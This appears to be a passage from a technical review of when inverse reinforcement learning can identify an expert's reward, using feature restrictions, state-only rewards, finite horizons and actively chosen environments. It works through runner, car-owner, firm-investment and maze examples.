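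The method works only if the people who visit each state together reveal all the patterns. Tran and colleagues can test the assumption on observed choices, but not on what a commuter would do in a place they never visit. Because everyone is in the same environment, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains, so the method also needs a known weighted average of the rewards in each state.

### Restricting the reward to known features

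Uniqueness can return if the observer is willing to rule out most rewards in advance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action:

r(s,a) = θ₁f₁(s,a) + … + θ_d f_d(s,a)

The observer knows the features f and has to find the weights θ. Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues adds these weights to the unknowns, and adds equations requiring that the reward have this form:

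| Rows for each action a | Columns for V₁ | Columns for V₂ | Columns for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts share a reward | I − γ₁T₁(a) | I − γ₂T₂(a) | 0 |
| The reward is a weighted sum | I − γ₁T₁(a) | 0 | f(a) |

There are now 2|S| + d unknowns. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, there are two cases:

- If some weighted sum of the features is the same nonzero number everywhere, the observer can find the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| + d − 1.
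- If no weighted sum is constant in this way, a rank of 2|S| + d determines the reward completely. Even the constant is settled, because adding one would produce a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features.

A hidden term leaves a weight undetermined only if the term is a weighted sum of the features. In the two-runner example, suppose the features are whether the runner is fit and whether the runner aims at A, with weights x and y. Adding sunny and rainy days gives four states, so the required rank is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. The matrix has rank 10, so the observer recovers the weights (2.20, 0) exactly. If the observer adds sunshine as a third feature, the required rank rises to 11 but the actual rank stays at 10, so the weight on sunshine could be anything.

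Larian and colleagues reach the related conclusion that what a machine can learn from being taught in a single environment depends on which differences in features the feasible trajectories can produce.

### A firm that decides how much to invest

Rolland and colleagues tested both results on a standard model of corporate investment from Strebulaev and Whited's *Dynamic Models and Structural Estimation in Corporate Finance* (2012). The state consists of the firm's capital k and its productivity z. The firm chooses an investment rate a, and its capital becomes (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Productivity is exogenous, meaning that the firm's choices don't affect it. Random shocks move its logarithm, which tends to drift back towards its average.

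The model has 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity. The observer watches two firms, whose shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The true reward is sales, plus capital left after depreciation, minus investment. Sales are productivity times the new capital stock raised to the power 0.55.

| What the observer assumes | Rank needed | Rank found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the form of the reward | 2 × 400 − 1 = 799 | 552 |
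| A weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment | 2 × 400 + 3 = 803 | 803 |

Without the features, the rank is 247 too low. The exogenous variable accounts for only 19 of the missing dimensions, one for each level of productivity beyond the first. Capital accounts for another 19. It moves the same way in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital produces the same shaping term in both, provided the firms share a discount factor. The other 209 must also be shaping terms that the two environments have in common. Observing firms in more varied environments might reveal some of these, but it cannot reveal the first 19 if the firms have no control over their productivity.

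With the three features, Rolland and colleagues recovered the weights 1, 1 and −1 exactly. An extra unit of sales is worth 1 to the firm, existing capital can be sold for 1, and new capital costs 1.

This success seems to depend on how the model rounds capital to 20 levels. Without rounding, a potential equal to the capital stock would change the reward by k − γ[(1 − δ)k + ak], a weighted sum of the second and third features. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a firm with weights 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would then invest exactly as much as one with weights 1, 1 and −1, however volatile its productivity, because the first firm would pay more for new capital but earn the difference back from owning it. If the observed firms share a discount factor, only the rounding and the limits of the grid can distinguish these two sets of weights. Observing a second firm with a different discount factor would distinguish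 them without relying on either.

Rolland and colleagues also tested the incorrect reward they had inferred without the features in a third environment, where the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. It still led to the optimal policy. This environment is far more volatile, but the firm has no more control over its productivity than before, so the errors in the reward don't change which policy is optimal.

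Economists often make predictions of this kind, for example about how people will respond to a change in market volatility. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the restrictions economists typically place on rewards are enough to identify most such predictions, if those restrictions are correct.

### When the features leave something out

If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, the observer may or may not find out. Suppose the observer leaves out fitness and assumes that the two runners care only about how much they enjoy running. The first runner's choices then require y = 1.10 and the second's require y = 0.55. No single y fits both, so with perfect data the observer knows something is missing. A compromise of 0.82 would predict that both run 69.5 per cent of the time, which is wrong for each.

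If the observer leaves out sunshine instead, the other two features, being fit and enjoying running, still explain both records perfectly. The observer gets the right weights for these two and an implied weight of zero for sunshine, which may be badly wrong. In general, the features explain the records perfectly whenever the true reward equals some weighted sum of them plus a hidden term. The observer then recovers the weighted sum by Theorem 7, and nothing in the experts' behaviour shows that the hidden term is missing. For the machine that can choose the weather, restricting the features only replaces an unknown g with an assumed zero.

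With real data, even a detectable omission can look like randomness. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot's features don't include distance from the table. A standard method would treat the push as evidence about the features the robot does have. Bobu and colleagues instead let the robot estimate how well any of its possible objectives explains the person's behaviour. In the terms used here, the robot estimates λ along with the weights, and a high λ under every set of weights is a warning that a feature may be missing.

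The warning can fail if the features explain the behaviour fairly well, because the robot may then treat the remaining misfit as slight noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the set of possible objectives grows, so that the robot needs much more human input to detect the problem. Adding features makes the set less likely to omit the true reward, but it also makes the weights harder to identify and an omission harder to detect.

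Evidence other than behaviour can sometimes expose the mistake. An earlier study of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, because there was little evidence of the right values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected those zeros. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted opposite changes in land use when the cost of replanting crops rose, a change similar to a fertiliser tax.

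## Can assumptions about the reward replace a second expert?

Observing one expert in one environment leaves one number undetermined for each state. A second expert can determine those numbers, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that an observer can also restrict the rewards under consideration, for example to those that depend only on the state. Under some restrictions, a single expert is enough. The inferred reward is then reliable only if the restriction is true. The expert's behaviour can sometimes reveal that it is false, because no reward of the assumed kind fits that behaviour.

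### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer assumes that the runner in the two-state example cares about being fit but is indifferent to running itself. Then y = 0, the log-odds L of aiming at A are γρx, and

x = L/(γρ)

With p = 1, γ = 1/2 and L = ln 3, this gives x = 2.20. The observer can therefore recover the whole reward, up to a constant, from one expert.

In general, if every action in a state has the same reward, the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues must give the same r(s) whichever action we put into it. Equating the results for an action a and a fixed reference action a₀ gives the equations of their Theorem 5:

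λ log [π(a|s) / π(a₀|s)] = γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] V(s′), for every state s and action a

A state-only reward fits the expert if and only if some function V solves all of these equations. In other words, where an action leads must fully explain how much the expert prefers it.

Their Corollary 3 shows that, if a solution exists, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix of differences T(a) − T(a₀) has rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues remark that this is the same test as for two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

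Suppose the second expert has a discount factor of 0 and so ignores the future. This expert takes all actions equally often if and only if the reward depends only on the state. Assuming a state-only reward is therefore equivalent to adding hypothetical data in which this expert takes all actions equally often, which is why the two tests agree.

Neither the assumption nor a real second expert can reveal a preference about something that no action affects, such as a liking for sunny weather.

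### When the data can expose a false assumption

The car owner's rewards do depend on the action. A service raises the chance of having a sound car next month by 0.25 if the car is sound now, and by 1 if it is worn. Let D be the value of a sound car minus the value of a worn one. If the rewards depended only on the car's condition, the log-odds of a service would be 0.8 × 0.25 × D for a sound car and 0.8 × D for a worn one. With λ = 1, the actual log-odds are −5.06 and 0.74, which give D = −25.3 and D = 0.93. No state-only reward fits both, so the observer can tell that the assumption is false.

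Cao and colleagues suggest that an observer in this position could take V to be the least-squares solution to the equations. For the car owner, this gives D = −0.61, so a worn car would be worth more than a sound one. In fact, a sound car is worth 4.68 more. By Theorem 1, any V has a matching reward that reproduces the owner's behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect this error by checking the fit.

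The runner's behaviour can't expose the assumption at all. The chance of reaching A depends only on the action, so the equations for states A and B are identical, and one value of V(A) − V(B) solves both. This is true whatever y is:

| True (x, y) | Inferred (x, y) | Predicted share of runs at p = 3/4 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.20, 0) | (2.20, 0) | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| (0, 1.10) | (2.20, 0) | 63.4% | 75% |
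| (4.39, −1.10) | (2.20, 0) | 63.4% | 50% |

An observer who assumed y = 0 would find a unique reward that fits all three people perfectly, but would be wrong about two of them. The check would expose the false assumption for someone who enjoys running only when fit, because that person would run more often when fit than when unfit, and the two equations would contradict each other.

### Decomposable environments

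*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) popularized the idea of recovering state-only rewards from a single environment. In the paper, two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Two states are also linked if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if every pair of states is linked.

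If transitions are deterministic and one action leads from a state to s₁ and another to s₂, the expert's choice between the two actions reveals the difference between V(s₁) and V(s₂). A chain of such links then gives the difference in V between any two states.

Fu and colleagues state their theorem without requiring deterministic transitions, but it can fail when transitions are random. For example, when p = 1/2, the runner could end up in A or B from either state, so the environment is decomposable. But running then has no effect on fitness, and a runner with y = 0 runs half the time whatever x is. The proof assumes that all the states the agent might reach next have the same potential, when only the expected potential has to be the same for every action.

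Cao and colleagues point out that the original condition doesn't make the role of actions precise. They note that an environment with only one action can be decomposable, although watching an expert there reveals nothing. In their corrected version, decomposability is the exact condition for identifying a state-only reward if one of two further requirements holds:

- The transitions are deterministic.
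- In every state, the agent has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

The second requirement fails only when p = 1/2, because both actions then have the same transition probabilities, even though the runner has two possible next states. Corollary 3 remains the exact test when neither requirement holds.

Decomposability itself can fail in ordinary-looking environments. On the chessboard-coloured grid whose edges wrap round, for example, black cells are not linked to white ones. Fu and colleagues suggest fixing this by letting the agent stay where it is in every state, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other.

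### Learning state-only rewards in practice

Fu and colleagues built a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to make moves that the classifier can't tell apart from the expert's. The classifier scores each move from s to s′ with the function

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the state-only reward and the other two terms are potential shaping. Even when the true reward ignores actions, the score must reflect how good each action is, and the shaping terms allow this. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward is state-only and the environment is deterministic and decomposable.

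Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but found a shaped version when it could also depend on the action. After they changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while one trained on the shaped reward did little better than an agent choosing at random.

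In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. Reusing the old policy gave a score of −58.8. Retraining with the learned state-only reward gave 130.3, and the robot learned to crawl on its hind legs. Retraining with the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred much better than the policy but fell far short of the true reward.

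Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered scores in tasks where nothing changed. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and only 892 with a state-only one; the expert scored 1,811. The state-only version was also slightly worse on the three other tasks. A large gap like the one on Half-Cheetah may mean that no state-only reward fits, but with neural networks, failed training could also cause it.

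### A task with a known end

One expert can also be enough if the task ends after a fixed number of decisions and the reward stays the same throughout. As the end approaches, later rewards matter less, so the same reward produces different policies at different times.

In the two-state example, suppose nothing counts after the last decision. The log-odds of aiming at A are then y for that decision, because it can't lead to any later reward. For every earlier decision they are y + γρx, as before. With p = 1 and γ = 1/2, all three runners run 75 per cent of the time before the last day. On the last day, the one who runs only to be fit runs 50 per cent of the time, the one who runs for pleasure 75 per cent, and the one who hates running 25 per cent. The last day gives the observer the same information as the expert with a discount factor of 0, but this time from a real record.

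To use this, the observer needs many repetitions of the task. The observer can no longer learn the policy from a single long record, because the expert faces each number of remaining decisions only once per repetition.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this succeeds in deterministic environments. With the temperature set to 1, an entropy-regularised expert follows each path from a given starting state with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The logarithm of the ratio of two such paths' probabilities therefore equals the difference between their total rewards. Finding the reward for each state and action from these differences is like working out the prices of goods from supermarket receipts, which is possible only if the baskets differ enough.

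Kim and colleagues found a simple test for environments in which any state and action can eventually lead to any other. If no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle (a path that returns to where it began), then a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant. Otherwise, no horizon does. The test takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

One place where the agent can stay put is enough to pass the test, since staying there is a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that neuroscientists studying a mouse's preferences use a maze where the mouse can choose not to move.

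### A three-state cycle

Cao and colleagues illustrate the result with a three-state example. From A the expert can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The cycles A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, so a long enough horizon will identify the reward. We can find how long by setting γ = 1 and starting the expert in A.

If the expert makes four decisions, it makes exactly two of them in A, whichever path it follows. An extra payment for every move out of A would then be worth the same on every path, so the expert's behaviour couldn't reveal it. With five decisions, the paths differ more:

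| States in which the expert decides | Decisions in A | Decisions in B | Decisions in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

There are three states, and three of these rows are linearly independent, so they identify the reward. Cao and colleagues use a horizon of seven, from a general formula, but five is enough.

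Suppose that λ = 1, moving from A to B pays 1, moving from C to B pays 2, and the other two moves pay nothing. An expert with five decisions can return to A with three, two or one of them left, and its choices there change as follows:

| Decisions left in A | Share choosing B | Log-odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 27% | −1 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.31 |

The first row shows that the reward for moving from A to B is 1 higher than the reward for moving from A to C. With two decisions left, the expert also considers the reward for the next move, which is B to A or C to B. This lowers the log-odds of choosing B over C by 2, so the reward for C to B must be 2 higher than the reward for B to A.

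With three decisions left, an expert who goes from A to B returns to A with one decision left. An expert who goes from A to C then moves from C to B and from B to A. Both routes include the move from B to A, so its reward cancels. The log-odds are therefore 1 plus the value of being in A with one decision left, minus the reward for C to B. From the first row, that value is log(1 + e), or 1.31, more than the reward for A to C. Since the observed log-odds are 0.31, the reward for C to B must be 2 more than the reward for A to C, and the observer has all four rewards up to a constant.

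If C led to A instead of B, every cycle would have length 2. The expert would be in A at every second decision, so a reward for leaving A would remain undetectable from the expert's behavior at any horizon.

This requires the task to have a known end. If the task continued forever, even assuming a state-only reward wouldn't be enough in the original three-state environment, because A has no link to B or C.

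### Random transitions

Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues extends the result to environments with chance. The policy at the last decision gives the reward in each state except for one unknown number, the value v(s) of being there with one decision left. Working backwards from the end, the observer can write the value at the start, for any sequence of actions, as

V₀(s₀) = known terms + Σₛ n(s) v(s)

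Here n(s) is the expected discounted number of decisions in state s under the sequence. The value at the start is the same for every sequence, so each sequence gives another equation for v. If every state is possible at the last decision, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the sequences give |S| linearly independent lists of n(s). For the runner with p = 1/2, actions never affect n(s), so no horizon is long enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

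This test is slow because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent test that runs in polynomial time. They applied it to a 5 × 5 grid in which each move succeeds nine times in ten and the task ends after 15 steps. A single expert was enough to identify the reward, but not when they removed the agent's chance of staying in the same cell.

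They also give a test for whether any constant reward fits. If every state is possible at every step, a grid of this size with four actions gives 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, so the equations will often have no solution if the reward changes over time.

Simple problems offer fewer ways to check assumptions about the reward. A runner with a constant reward runs equally often on every day but the last, so a gradual loss of interest would be obvious. But suppose someone runs purely for pleasure, with y = 1.10, and does not enjoy it on the last day. They run 75 per cent of the time and then 50 per cent, just like someone who runs only to be fit. The observer would wrongly infer (2.20, 0), and nothing in the record would contradict it.

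The observer must also know what the expert expects after the record ends. Suppose the runner still values being fit the next day, at the same 2.20. The runner then has no reason to behave differently on the last day and runs 75 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks that nothing counts after the last day will again find a unique reward that fits perfectly, (0, 1.10), and wrongly conclude that the runner runs for pleasure.

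### Rewards that rarely change

If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity includes one free number per state for each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by preferring simple explanations. Their first method searches for a reward that fits the behaviour and switches as few times as possible.

The method works backwards, finding the longest stretch at the end of the task that one constant reward can explain, then the longest stretch before that, and so on. This is safe because whether a constant reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on what follows. If the values at the end of the stretch change, shaping with a fixed potential can compensate while keeping the reward constant over time. Shehab and colleagues prove that no fitting reward has fewer switches than the one this method finds.

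The proof does not guarantee that the true reward has the minimum number of switches, or that only one reward does. A short stretch may not identify the reward within it, in which case the algorithm picks one that fits. For the person who loses all pleasure in running on the last day, the true reward switches once, but the constant reward (2.20, 0) never switches, so the method selects it over the true reward.

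In the experiments, the true reward on a 5 × 5 grid switched five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the method found every switch. With estimated policies, Shehab and colleagues allowed for sampling error and averaged over ten different rewards:

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

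The method never overestimated the number of switches. With less data, more behaviours fit the observations, and a simpler reward can explain some of them. But an observer with 200,000 trajectories would usually conclude that the expert's aims had changed once instead of five times.

### Rewards built from a few features

The second method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features whose weights change over time. Unlike in the last section, the observer doesn't know the features. If the rewards for each step are the columns of a matrix, the rank of that matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is very hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a standard substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

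Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent that sometimes wants to go home and sometimes wants water, so the true reward had two features. The method closely recovered both features and their changing weights. However, many pairs of features describe the same rewards, and the researchers used the true features to choose the pair for this comparison. An observer of a real expert wouldn't know the true features, and might find the right rewards without recognising "home" and "water" in them.

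A better test is whether the recovered reward predicts the agent's behaviour in new environments, one with added barriers and one with sticky cells that are hard to leave. The scores below are log-likelihoods, so higher (closer to zero) is better. All the learned rewards come from the exact policy in the original grid.

| Basis for the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
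| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic IRL, an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came very close to the true one in both grids, but the simulated agent's reward did have two features, which favoured the low-rank method. In the grid with barriers, copying the old policy beat both other IRL methods, so using a reward based on the wrong assumptions can be worse than using no reward.

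When the reward may change at every step, some reward always fits, so real behaviour can't refute a preference for few switches or few features in the way that the car owner's behaviour refuted a state-only reward. With an exact policy, however, the true reward must switch at least as often as the one the method finds, so finding a switch at nearly every step would show that the expert's reward isn't mostly constant. Finding few switches doesn't show that the reward is mostly constant, because the true reward may switch more often.

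## How many environments are needed when the learner can choose them?

An observer who can choose the environments needs to assume less about the reward, because they can look for environments where competing explanations predict different behaviour. The early theory of how to choose environments assumes strict experts. Each choice such an expert makes gives only an inequality on the reward, so two environments are no longer enough, but the number needed can still be small.

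### Narrowing down a strict expert's reward

In the two-state example, a strict runner runs when y + γρx is positive and rests when it is negative. Each value of p therefore gives a line through the origin of the (x, y) plane, and the runner's choice shows which side of the line the true reward is on. Suppose the true reward is (2.20, 0) and γ = 1/2:

| p | Effect of a run | Runner's choice | What the observer learns |
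|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always makes the runner fit | Runs | y ≥ −x/2 |
| 0 | Always makes the runner unfit | Rests | y ≤ x/2 |
| 3/4 | Makes the runner fit three times in four | Runs | y ≥ −x/4 |
| 1/4 | Makes the runner fit one time in four | Rests | y ≤ x/4 |

The first two environments leave a wedge of possible rewards with its point at the origin, in which the runner wants to be fit and any liking or dislike of running is at most half as strong as that desire. The other two environments halve the width of the wedge. If the observer had tried p = 0.99 instead of p = 3/4, they would have learned only that y ≥ −0.49x, which adds little to what they learned from p = 1.

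More environments can make the wedge as narrow as we like, but they cannot determine the reward's scale. The rewards (2.20, 0) and (4.39, 0) are on the same side of every line through the origin, so no environment can distinguish them, and this part of the ambiguity is representational.

With d states, the reward functions consistent with the expert's observed behavior form a polytope in d dimensions. The learner looks for environments that will each rule out a large part of it.

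### When any environment is possible

Amin and Singh first suppose that the observer can create any transitions between the d states. The reward depends only on the state, and the observer sees what the agent does in every state.

The method begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. If it stays, its current state is at least as good as the other. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

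The observer then measures every other state against the best and worst states. In each state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Economists use similar gambles to measure utility. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 1 − α per step.

Suppose a state's true value is 0.3. With α = 1/2, the agent takes the gamble, so the learner can infer that the state is worth at most 0.5. With α = 3/4, the agent stays, so the state is worth at least 0.25. Each further environment halves the remaining range. Every state has its own gamble, so the learner can narrow the ranges for all states at the same time.

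The method finds the normalised reward to within ε in every state, using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough, with roughly ten for each tournament and ten for the gambles. So few are needed because the learner can get answers to up to 1,000 questions from one environment with 1,000 states.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

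Since nobody can control an agent's environment so completely, Amin and Singh also consider an observer who has to choose from a fixed set of environments, such as the mazes made by moving walls. The observer now tries to make the region of rewards that fit the agent's behavior as small as possible, measured by volume, or by probability if the observer has a prior.

Their greedy algorithm always picks the environment that would remove the most volume in the worst case. In many problems, a greedy choice that looks good at first can lead to poor results later, but the harm is limited here because the volume removed is submodular, which means that observations have diminishing returns. Each observation removes all the rewards that don't fit it. Earlier observations may already have removed some of these, which reduces the volume a new observation removes, but they can never increase it.

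Suppose some strategy is guaranteed to remove a target volume with n environments. Because of diminishing returns, there is always an environment that closes at least 1/n of the gap between the volume removed so far and the target. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each choice leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the previous gap. After n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume, the gap is at most ε. If the best strategy needs 10 environments, about 46 greedy choices are enough to reduce the gap to 1 per cent of the starting volume.

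This guarantee is about volume, and a region with little volume can still be long and thin, like the wedge, so two rewards at its opposite ends may differ a lot. The maze experiment is more reassuring because it measured the error in the reward itself.

Amin and Singh used the same simulated agents and 10 × 10 mazes as in their single-maze test, in which the best square was worth 10. The observer could now add a new maze in each round and see the agent's choice in every square. An exact greedy choice would have taken too long to compute, so the program compared 10 randomly generated mazes each time, using 1,000 sampled rewards that still fitted the agent's choices. It then used a maximum-margin rule to pick one of the remaining rewards. The table gives average errors over 20 simulations.

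| How the observer chose mazes | Number of mazes | Error on the worst square |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came from using many mazes, however they were chosen. But the greedy method was still improving while the random methods seemed to level off, perhaps because typical random mazes could add little more information.

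### Adding a known reward

Amin and colleagues let the observer vary the known task reward added to a person's private reward. The environment can then be very simple. In every state, the person can stay or go to a reference state, where they remain and receive no reward.

Suppose the runner is in A and B is the reference state. The runner can stay fit or become unfit for good, and running itself doesn't matter to them. The observer charges a fee for each day in A, which is a negative task reward. A strict runner stays as long as the fee is less than x. If the observer knows at first only that x is between −4 and 4, the search goes like this:

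| Fee | Runner's choice | Remaining range for x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay in A | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | Stay in A | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | Go to B | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | Go to B | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | Go to B | 2 to 2.25 |
| 2.125 | Stay in A | 2.125 to 2.25 |

After six choices, the midpoint of the range is 2.19, and the true value is 2.20. With more states, each state has its own fee and the searches run in parallel, so the number of tasks is of order log(1/ε) regardless of the number of states. Tournaments are unnecessary because each state can be compared with the same reference state.

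The fee also determines the scale of the reward. A runner who valued being fit at 4.39 would act exactly like this one in all four environments of the earlier table, but would still stay in A at a fee of 3. The observer already knows the fee, so the fee at which the runner gives up measures x in the same units.

The general proof uses the same idea. If two private rewards differ by more than a constant, the learner can set the task reward to minus the second. A person with the second reward is then indifferent between all states, while a person with the first prefers some states to others, so a suitable environment will distinguish them. A task reward also lets the learner identify someone whose private reward is constant, which no series of environments could do alone. Such a person would leave A at any fee above zero and stay for any payment.

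If the observer can change only the task reward and not the environment, they may be unable to identify the person's reward. Amin and colleagues show that the available policies must differ enough in how much time they spend in each state, and their bound on the error grows as these differences shrink. In the extreme case where the person's actions affect nothing, the observer learns nothing about the person's reward from them, whatever the task reward.

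### When the learner cannot choose the tasks

A household robot usually has to deal with whatever tasks come up. If the same task comes up every day, the robot may never identify its owner's reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy what the owner did the first time. Amin and colleagues therefore count the robot's mistakes. In each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the owner objects and demonstrates what they would have done.

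The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible private rewards and acts as if the centre were the true one. Let θ be the true private reward, c the centre and R the known task reward. Let u list the discounted share of time that the robot's policy spends in each state, and u* the same for the person's policy. After a mistake, the robot knows that

(θ + R) · (u* − u) > ε

(c + R) · (u* − u) ≤ 0

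The first line holds because the person objected, and the second because the robot chose the best policy for c. Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward:

(θ − c) · (u* − u) > ε

The true reward is therefore on one side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre. The robot discards the other half and computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the half it keeps.

Suppose the unknowns in the two-state example are x and y, and the robot starts with a circle of radius 3 around (0, 0). With p = 1, it has no reason to prefer running or resting, and it recommends resting. The runner objects and runs, so the robot keeps the half of the circle where y + x/2 is positive. The smallest ellipse around this half has 77 per cent of the circle's area, and its centre, (0.45, 0.89), is the robot's new guess. If the next task has p = 0, the robot uses this guess and wrongly recommends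 running. The runner objects again, and the robot cuts the ellipse.

With d unknowns, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because the robot never discards a reward within ε/2 of the true one in every state. So the robot makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is of order d² log(d/ε).

In the worst case, any method makes at least order d log(1/ε) mistakes. To show this, Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that both answers are equally likely given what the robot knows. The robot is therefore wrong about half the time. After d such questions, it has made about d/2 mistakes and halved its uncertainty about each state. A robot that chooses its own tasks can ask about all the states at once, so it needs only order log(1/ε) tasks. The upper bound on mistakes is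 much larger than the lower bound. For 10 unknowns and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is about 1,000 and the lower bound is less than 10.

Both bounds assume that the person reveals a whole policy. In a version with single demonstrations, each demonstration starts from the state where the robot went wrong, since one from the beginning might never reach it. The robot waits for a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound on the number of mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

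Later work on a closely related problem measures the total loss instead of counting mistakes. In each round, the learner sees a set of options, each with d attributes, recommends one and then sees what the expert chooses. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, gave an efficient method whose total loss over T rounds is of order d ln T. Other methods keep the total loss below a fixed limit however large T is, and Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, gave the first efficient one whose limit has the lowest possible order in d. That order is √d when the vectors of attributes and hidden weights have length at most 1. In their example, a junior doctor watches a senior one choose treatments, and the total loss stays below 13√d however many patients there are.

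Even this excellent performance is little evidence that the learner has found the hidden weights. Gupta and colleagues guarantee only that the final guess is within about 1.46 of the true weights, while a guess of zero would be within 1. The learner makes good recommendations for the patients who arrive, but may be badly wrong about what the senior doctor would do for others.

### Direction and strength of preference

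For an entropy-regularised expert, two environments that pass the rank condition give the exact reward up to a constant. For strict experts, the logarithmic count grows without limit as ε shrinks. The results differ because a strict expert's choices show only the direction of a preference, while an entropy-regularised expert's choice frequencies also show its strength. At p = 1, for example, a strict runner's choice shows only that y + x/2 is not negative, while an entropy-regularised runner who runs 75 per cent of the time shows that y + x/2 is 1.10.

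In general, no finite number of environments could determine a strict expert's exact reward. With two actions and d states, there are only 2^d deterministic policies, so a finite series of experiments can sort the rewards into only finitely many groups, but there are infinitely many possible rewards, even after normalisation. By contrast, two choice probabilities are real numbers and can determine two unknown real numbers exactly.

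However, this comparison favours the entropy-regularised expert because it ignores how much data each expert requires. An observer can learn a strict expert's choice in a state by seeing it act there once, but would need unlimited observations to learn that an entropy-regularised expert runs exactly 75 per cent of the time. Learning from two environments with unlimited data is therefore not necessarily easier than learning from 30 environments with one observation per state.

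*Human irrationality* (2021) supports the general point that randomness can be useful. It proves that Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational choice. In some cases, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. These results hold only if the observer knows the correct model of the person's irrationality.

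### Designing informative environments in practice

Later methods usually allow for some randomness in the expert's choices and work with a few demonstrations. They differ mainly in how they define informativeness. *AMBER*, by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, looks for environments that maximise the entropy of the expert's behaviour. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks demonstrations by how much information they are expected to give about the reward. In its preliminary tests, with artificial demonstrations in small grids, this reduced uncertainty and improved the learner's performance.

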